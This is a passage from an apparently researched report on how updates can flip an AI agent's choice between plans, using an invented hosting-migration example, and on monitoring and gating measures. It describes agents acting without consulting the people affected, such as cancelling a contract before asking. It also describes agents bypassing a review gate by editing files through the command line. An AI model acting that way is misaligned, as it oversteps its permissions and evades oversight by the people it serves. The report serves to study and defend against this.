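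This worked far better than editing components, but a minor change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect. The direction was evidently tied to the prompt's format. An investigator who finds a direction in one hosting task should therefore check that it still works when the list of services is rewritten.

Steering can also succeed for the wrong reason, because a strong enough push in any of many directions might flip a near-tie. One safeguard is to try random directions at the same strength. *The Direction of Ignorance* did this and found that the random changes made the model worse at maths, while weakening the signal for common words did not.

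The size of the push also matters. Suppose the update moved the agent's activity by 2 units along the urgency direction. The investigator should add 2 units to the old version and subtract 2 from the new one. If the old version then picks Plan B and the new one returns to Plan A, the shift along this direction probably caused the different choice. If the old version switches to Plan B only after a push of 10 units, the direction can influence the choice, but the update must have changed it mainly in some other way.

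### Finding the training examples

Training-data attribution estimates which examples gave a model a certain behaviour. The best evidence that it can work on an ordinary training run comes from *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), which studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published training data. The model had learned an unwanted behaviour during its last stage of training, which used 378,341 pairs of better and worse answers. It refused harmful requests, but complied about 7% of the time if the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

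Xiao and Aranguri gave the earlier version of the model two responses to the same request, one from before that training and one from after, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. They averaged this difference over 150 requests to represent the change in behaviour. They also recorded the difference in activity between the better and worse answers in every training pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of their difference matched that of the average.

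Retraining the model without the 30,000 top-ranked pairs cut the harmful responses by 63%, and retraining it with the "better" and "worse" labels swapped on those pairs cut them by 78%. The ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients, which measure how each example changes the weights. In many of the pairs responsible, a grading model had rated an answer that complied with a harmful request as better.

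For the hosting agent, the two responses would be the openings of Plan B and Plan A, both read from the saved history. The top pairs on the list might then be ones in which the better answer acts at once and the worse one asks first. But even in the OLMo experiment, the cause was spread over thousands of examples, and removing them did not eliminate all of the behaviour.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, come closer to studying how training changes decisions. They fit a simple formula that predicts a model's behaviour from its internal features, then estimate how each training example shifts that formula. This method would be suitable for studying value weights if the formula held across many of an agent's choices.

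Tracing a behaviour to its training is less reliable when a model learns by trial and error, as many agents do. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used extra rewards to teach a small model to answer one nonsense word with another, so it was known in advance which attempts taught the behaviour. The standard methods seemed to find those attempts at more than four times the chance rate. But ranking training steps only by how much they changed the model did as well or better in two of three training runs, because the methods had mostly found the steps where the model learned anything, not specifically this behaviour.

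When Nautiyal tried to pick out individual attempts, the results changed between training runs, and even between two sets of responses from the same trained model. The behaviour also varied: under identical settings, the three models gave the trained answer in 100%, 40% and 70% of tests. The developer therefore can't tell from one retrained hosting agent whether a batch of examples mattered. They need several agents retrained without that batch, and several retrained without an equal number of randomly chosen examples.

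The make-up of the training data can also mislead an investigator. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a set of tests in which 84.9% of successful attacks on agents arrived through replies from online services. But 84.6% of the test tasks delivered their attacks that way, so the figure isn't evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to such replies. Similarly, if most of the top-ranked hosting examples come from support chats, the investigator should first check what share of the training data comes from support chats.

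### From single actions to plans

None of these studies traces an agent's choice between plans to a change in its weights or to its training data. Aghzal and colleagues come closest with their web agent, but they examined only single actions in one version of one model. They also suspect that commitment to a plan may build up gradually across many features and steps. If so, there may be no single moment when an investigator can read or change it.

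Work comparing two versions of an agent on long tasks only describes their behaviour. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with a version trained on 363 office tasks, using the same prompts and tools for both. On 731 software problems, the share of runs that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3% after training, and the average number of added lines of code fell from 415.5 to 111.7.

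These are large changes in how an agent works, on a kind of task it wasn't trained on. But Mehta and colleagues make no claim about internal mechanisms, and they say the experiment can't separate the effects of its two training stages. The experiment also covers only one training run.

### What a justified causal claim would say

Most explanations of agents' failures come from reading transcripts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models review 41 papers on the subject. One model counted one paper, and the other counted three, that restored a working state partway through a run and let the same agent continue. By Pakhomov and Nijkamp's standard, researchers who blame something in an agent's history must change only that thing, continue from a restored state, and report how well that state matches the original.

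The same standard makes sense for training. With invented figures, a justified claim about the hosting agent might read:

The updated version chooses Plan B in 88% of runs that start from the history saved on day one, with the same instructions, tools and servers. Five copies choose it in 20% to 35% of runs when trained without 3,000 examples that reward acting before asking. Five copies trained without 3,000 random examples choose it in 80% to 90%.

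The claim specifies the decision, the change, the comparison and the size of the effect, and it covers only this one choice. The investigator would also need the crossed test to show that the examples explain why the payroll team was not consulted. Showing that the examples made the agent value speed more in general would require evidence of the same shift in other decisions.

Sometimes a flip has no single cause. With the three batches, any two were enough to flip the decision, so removing one won't restore Plan A. If random noise or unrelated training flips the decision just as easily, the flip happened because Plan A's lead was tiny, and it hardly matters which change erased that lead.

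A cause can also be too widespread to remove. Nautiyal cites a study in which sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, came from examples throughout the training data. Filtering them out would have meant discarding much of the data. If the hosting agent learned to favour speed in the same way, the developer could describe the kind of example responsible but couldn't produce a short list to delete.

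## Judging how serious the flip is and making it less likely

Tracing a flip to its source can take weeks, but the company has to decide sooner whether to withdraw the update. The flip's consequences are a better guide than the size of the value shift, since a shift of only 0.02 can replace Plan A with Plan B.

### Four questions about the consequences

**Who gains and who loses from the flip?** A finance director who gives speed a weight of 0.8 gains 3 points from the flip, while a payroll clerk who gives it a weight of 0.1 loses 4. If only the finance director reviews the agent's work, the flip will look like an improvement.

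**Can anyone undo it?** The company should compare how long it usually takes to notice a problem with how long it has to reverse one. If noticing usually takes a week, a 72-hour window for withdrawing the cancellation will probably close before anyone notices.

To estimate how many tasks contain the same close choice, the investigator can take a few hundred of the agent's past decisions, measure the top option's lead over the runner-up in each, and count how many leads are small. Felicio found that a count like this works well for single tokens. On 45 sets of model-written text, the share of positions where the top token led by less than 1 in log-probability had a correlation of 0.991 with how readily choices flipped. Cut-offs of 0.5 and 2 gave almost the same ranking, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

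The sample should cover different kinds of work. An agent can behave the same way each time it repeats one task and still lack a coherent strategy across tasks, according to *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026).

**Do all copies of the agent flip together?** Every copy runs on the same model weights, so an update reaches all of them at once. Suppose 1,000 companies give the agent the hosting task, and an update moves w from 0.49 to 0.51. At temperature 0.05, the number of companies on Plan B rises from about 119 to 881. If the companies' circumstances differed, so that their tipping points were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the same update would change the leading plan for only 50 of them. Simultaneous flips are also harder to undo, because an old host that can reinstate a dozen contracts in a week may not be able to reinstate 800.

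### Why counting behaviour warns late

Suppose each of several updates adds 0.01 to w, starting from 0.45. Testers run the agent 100 times at each value and count how often it picks Plan B. At temperature 0.05, they can expect the following:

| Weight on speed | Plan A's lead | Log-odds of Plan B | Plan B runs in 100 | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.5 | −10 | about 0 | 0.5% |
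| 0.47 | 0.3 | −6 | 0.2 | 22% |
| 0.48 | 0.2 | −4 | 2 | 84% |
| 0.49 | 0.1 | −2 | 12 | almost 100% |
| 0.51 | −0.1 | 2 | 88 | almost 100% |

The testers will probably see nothing unusual until w reaches 0.48, two updates before the tie, and they may dismiss two odd runs in 100 as noise. But the log-odds rise by 2 with every update, so someone who reads −10 at w = 0.45 and −8 at w = 0.46 can predict the tie four updates ahead.

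Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, work out how easily an outsider can detect a small change in a model by sampling its output. With only two options, their measure of detectability reduces to

p(1 − p)d²/τ²,

where p is the chance of one option, d is the change in the gap between the two scores, and τ is the temperature. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to this measure. In the hosting example, p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the tie and about 0.000045 at w = 0.45, so detecting the same tiny shift takes roughly 5,500 times as many runs at 0.45.

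They use this result to monitor commercial models. They search for short prompts for which a model's most likely first tokens are nearly tied, then check from time to time whether the mix of answers has changed. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only the model's output.

The same method would work for the hosting agent. If a fee at the old host lowers Plan A's score by 0.5 points, the two plans tie for an agent at w = 0.45. One update to w = 0.46 then raises the number of runs that choose Plan B from 50 in 100 to 88. A tester can therefore also get an early warning from counting runs, if they first adjust the scenario so that the plans tie.

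### What an early warning requires

Someone has to know in advance which decision to watch. A company can start from the actions that would harm it most, such as cancelling a contract or deleting a backup, and work back to the choices that lead to them, but it will still miss any choice that nobody thought of.

Reading the margin directly also requires log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, returned them. Where log-probabilities are available, monitoring a model for changes is cheap. Sending the single letter "x" every hour and averaging the log-probabilities of the first token in the reply would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that compare answers.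 In tests on small open models, this could reveal a single step of fine-tuning, though low-rank fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect.

This kind of alarm indicates that the model or its servers have changed, but not in which direction. The company would use it to decide when to measure the hosting decision again.

Finally, the shift has to be gradual. If an update moves w from 0.45 to 0.51 in one step, there are no readings in between, so the developer has to measure the margin before releasing the update.

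Even without an update, a rare choice is more likely to appear as more people use the agent. At w = 0.47, 100 test runs will most likely contain no Plan B, but if 1,000 companies use the agent, there is a 92% chance that at least one gets it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast such cases from the probability that each prompt will produce the behaviour, even if it hasn't yet done so. The researchers find the trend among the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extend it to a larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and older models, which didn't change during the study, so the method forecasts the effect of more use, not of the next update.

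### Measures compared

None of the experiments behind these measures involved a value shift.

| Measure | How it would work in the hosting task | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require evidence before a committing action | The harness blocks the cancellation until the service owners have replied | Delay, and the work of writing the conditions | Errors in software repair |
| Schedule plan reviews | Someone compares Plans A and B again on set days | Interruptions to runs that were going well | One plan inserted into coding runs, with no repeated reviews |
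| Put reversible steps first | The agent copies the services before it cancels anything | Paying two hosts for a while | No direct test |
| Train for wider margins | Training penalises small gaps between the leading options | Lower accuracy | Rounding noise |
| Train for consistent behaviour | Training rewards repeated runs that agree | Many extra runs, and a risk of consistent failure | Run-to-run variation |

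### Requiring evidence before the agent commits

Coding agents often edit a program before they have read enough of it. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ECLoop, a program that sits between an agent and the code to prevent this. For each problem, a language model lists what the agent should observe before it edits or submits, such as the other functions that call the one it wants to change. The agent can read and search freely. When it tries to edit, ECLoop checks the record of commands and results, and holds the edit if something on the list is missing, even if the agent claims to have looked.

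On SWE-bench Verified, ECLoop raised the share of problems solved by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points across two models and two harnesses. In the best case, GPT-5-mini went from 56.2% to 68.0%, solving 68 problems it had failed before and failing 9 it had solved. The agents also used 1.4% to 12.1% fewer tokens, because they wasted less work on bad edits. In a test on 100 problems, the agent solved 68 with the full ECLoop but only 58 when it was shown the list and its edits weren't blocked.

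A gate can limit the harm from a flip without changing what the agent prefers. An agent at w = 0.51 still favours Plan B, but it can't cancel until the owners have replied. The gate's conditions have to involve the owners, because an agent that only had to read the contract could read it and cancel anyway.

Two features of ECLoop would be risky here. The model that drives the agent also writes the list of conditions, so an update that favours speed might lead to a shorter list. The company should write the conditions itself. ECLoop also lets an action through after holding it three times, and Xu and colleagues attribute the few newly failed problems to this. A cancellation held for the third time should go to a person instead.

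### Reviewing the plan

A review will achieve little if the agent does it alone. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, an agent told to reconsider kept its approach every time, whereas ordering it to switch worked. Xu and colleagues had models review and revise their own finished patches up to three times, which lowered the share of problems solved by 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points.

The scorecard is a reason to expect the same from the hosting agent. The agent gives speed a weight of w = 0.51, so Plan B leads by 2.1 points after deducting 2 points from Plan A for returning to it after a cancellation, and the agent will confirm its choice. A reviewer who uses the company's weight of 0.2 for speed scores the return at 5.2 and Plan B at 4.2, and orders the agent back to Plan A. The reviewer's values therefore matter more than the number of reviews, and the first review has to happen while the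 old host still lets customers withdraw a cancellation.

The nearest thing to a test of plan reviews is PAUSE, a system that stops a coding agent at its first edit and gives it a written plan. Thupakula (2026) audited its published runs in *Before the First Edit?*. With the SWE-agent harness, the number of problems solved rose from 251 to 325 out of 500. With the Pi harness, it rose from 185 to 215, but only 260 of the 500 runs received a plan. Calls to the editing tool triggered PAUSE, but agents could also change files through the command line. Of the 239 runs it never interrupted, 136 ended with changes to existing Python files.

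A hosting agent could cancel by email, through the host's website or by letting a payment lapse. A gate or review tied to one "cancel" tool would miss all three. The company would be safer asking the host to accept a cancellation only from a named employee.

PAUSE intervenes once, so its results don't show how often to review a two-week task. Frequent reviews could do harm, because Xu and colleagues cite evidence that intervening can rescue a failing run but disrupt one that would have succeeded.

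### Putting reversible steps first

Planning researchers have long recommended delaying each decision until something forces it, an approach called least commitment. In the hosting task, the agent would copy every service to the new host, check that the copies work, and cancel the old contract last.

Suppose this version of Plan B scores 7 on speed and 5 on caution, instead of 9 and 3. Its total is 5 + 2w, which still equals Plan A's at w = 0.5, so the same value shift flips the decision. But for a company with a weight of 0.2 on speed, the flip now lowers the value of the result from 7.2 to 5.4, instead of to 4.2. The company also has most of the two weeks to notice the flip, but it pays both hosts during that time.

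### Training for wider margins

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tried to make near-ties rarer through training. At each token, they added a penalty of

max(0, m − gap),

where the gap is the difference between the two highest token scores and m is a target. With m = 1.5, a gap of 0.5 adds a penalty of 1, and a gap of 2 adds none. They set m to twice the size of the larger disturbances that batching caused, to allow for the worst case.

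When Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on maths problems with the penalty, batching flipped 128 tokens, 35% fewer than the 197 it flipped after training without the penalty. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%. A smaller target lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points but prevented fewer flips.

Training left fewer near-ties, but those that remained were just as fragile, and the median gap at which flips happened was still 0.125. Training on maths also did not help with programming problems, so a developer would have to train on decisions much like the hosting one and then measure whether the margin on the hosting decision had widened. The model was tiny by current standards, and the only disturbance was rounding noise, which is far weaker than an update to an agent's values.

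The penalty supports whichever token already leads, correct or not. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty first tried supporting the correct token instead, but this raised low-ranked tokens and created new near-ties with the leader. If a developer applied the penalty after the flip, it would widen Plan B's lead.

### Training for consistent behaviour

Another approach is to reward an agent for doing the same thing each time. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) ran an agent repeatedly from the same starting point and compared the runs step by step. Equivalent actions scored 0, contradictory ones 1, and unclear cases 0.5. They added up the scores, giving later steps less weight, and trained a small network to predict the total from the agent's history. They then gave the agent more reward when the predicted total was low.

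On one set of tool-use tasks, this halved the relative variation in how quickly Qwen2.5-3B made progress. Variation fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark but rose by 14% in the eighth, partly because the agent's average progress on one task dropped from 0.375 to 0.125. Abichandani and colleagues acknowledge that their training can reinforce unsuccessful behaviour. The main tests covered only eight tasks per benchmark.

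The hosting example shows how this could happen after a flip. If an agent picks Plan B with probability p, two runs choose different plans with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 21% whether p is 12%, as in the old version, or 88%, as in the updated one. Both versions therefore get the same reward, but training would tend to push the old one towards always choosing Plan A and the updated one towards always choosing Plan B.

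### Steadiness, randomness and bad choices

A majority vote among several runs has the same weakness. With three runs, it lowers the chance of Plan B from 12% to 4% before the update and raises it from 88% to 96% afterwards. In Mehta's question-answering experiments, voting among three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 points, because an early wrong action often led every run to the same wrong answer. Such consistent mistakes made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors and 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's.

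It worked better to accept an answer only when all three runs agreed. This gave 87% to 88% accuracy for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered. The rule would still miss most flips in the hosting task, because all three runs pick Plan B 68% of the time after the update.

A developer should therefore train for wider margins or greater consistency only after the people affected have confirmed that the agent's current choice is right. Even then, an agent trained this way will be slower to change its choice if the company later has good reason to value speed more.

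Choosing actions more randomly can make two agents behave more alike. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) prove how much randomness is enough. Suppose the agents' values for any action differ by at most D, and both choose by the softmax rule at a temperature of at least D/κ. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is then at most 2κ. To prove this, they split the log of the ratio between the agents' probabilities for an action into two parts. One is the difference in the action's value divided by the temperature, and the other is the difference in the logs of the totals used to scale the probabilities. Neither part can exceed κ.

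The theorem holds regardless of why the values differ, so it also covers a value shift. In the hosting example, the two versions' scores differ by at most 0.12. The theorem's limit on divergence is 0.24 at temperature 1, where the actual divergence is 0.005, and 4.8 at temperature 0.05, where the actual divergence is 1.5.

Constant high randomness makes an agent worse at its task, so Hussing and colleagues raise the temperature only where two value estimates from the same training run disagree, and lower it as the estimates converge. On 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the differences between separately trained agents by up to 100 times and kept performance competitive, though the agents learned somewhat more slowly. They didn't test language models or deliberate changes in values.

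Entropy regularization also removes most of the jump, but at temperature 1 nearly half of the 1,000 companies get Plan B even before the update. When a company can cancel a contract only once, requiring a check before cancellation protects it better than making the average change more smoothly.
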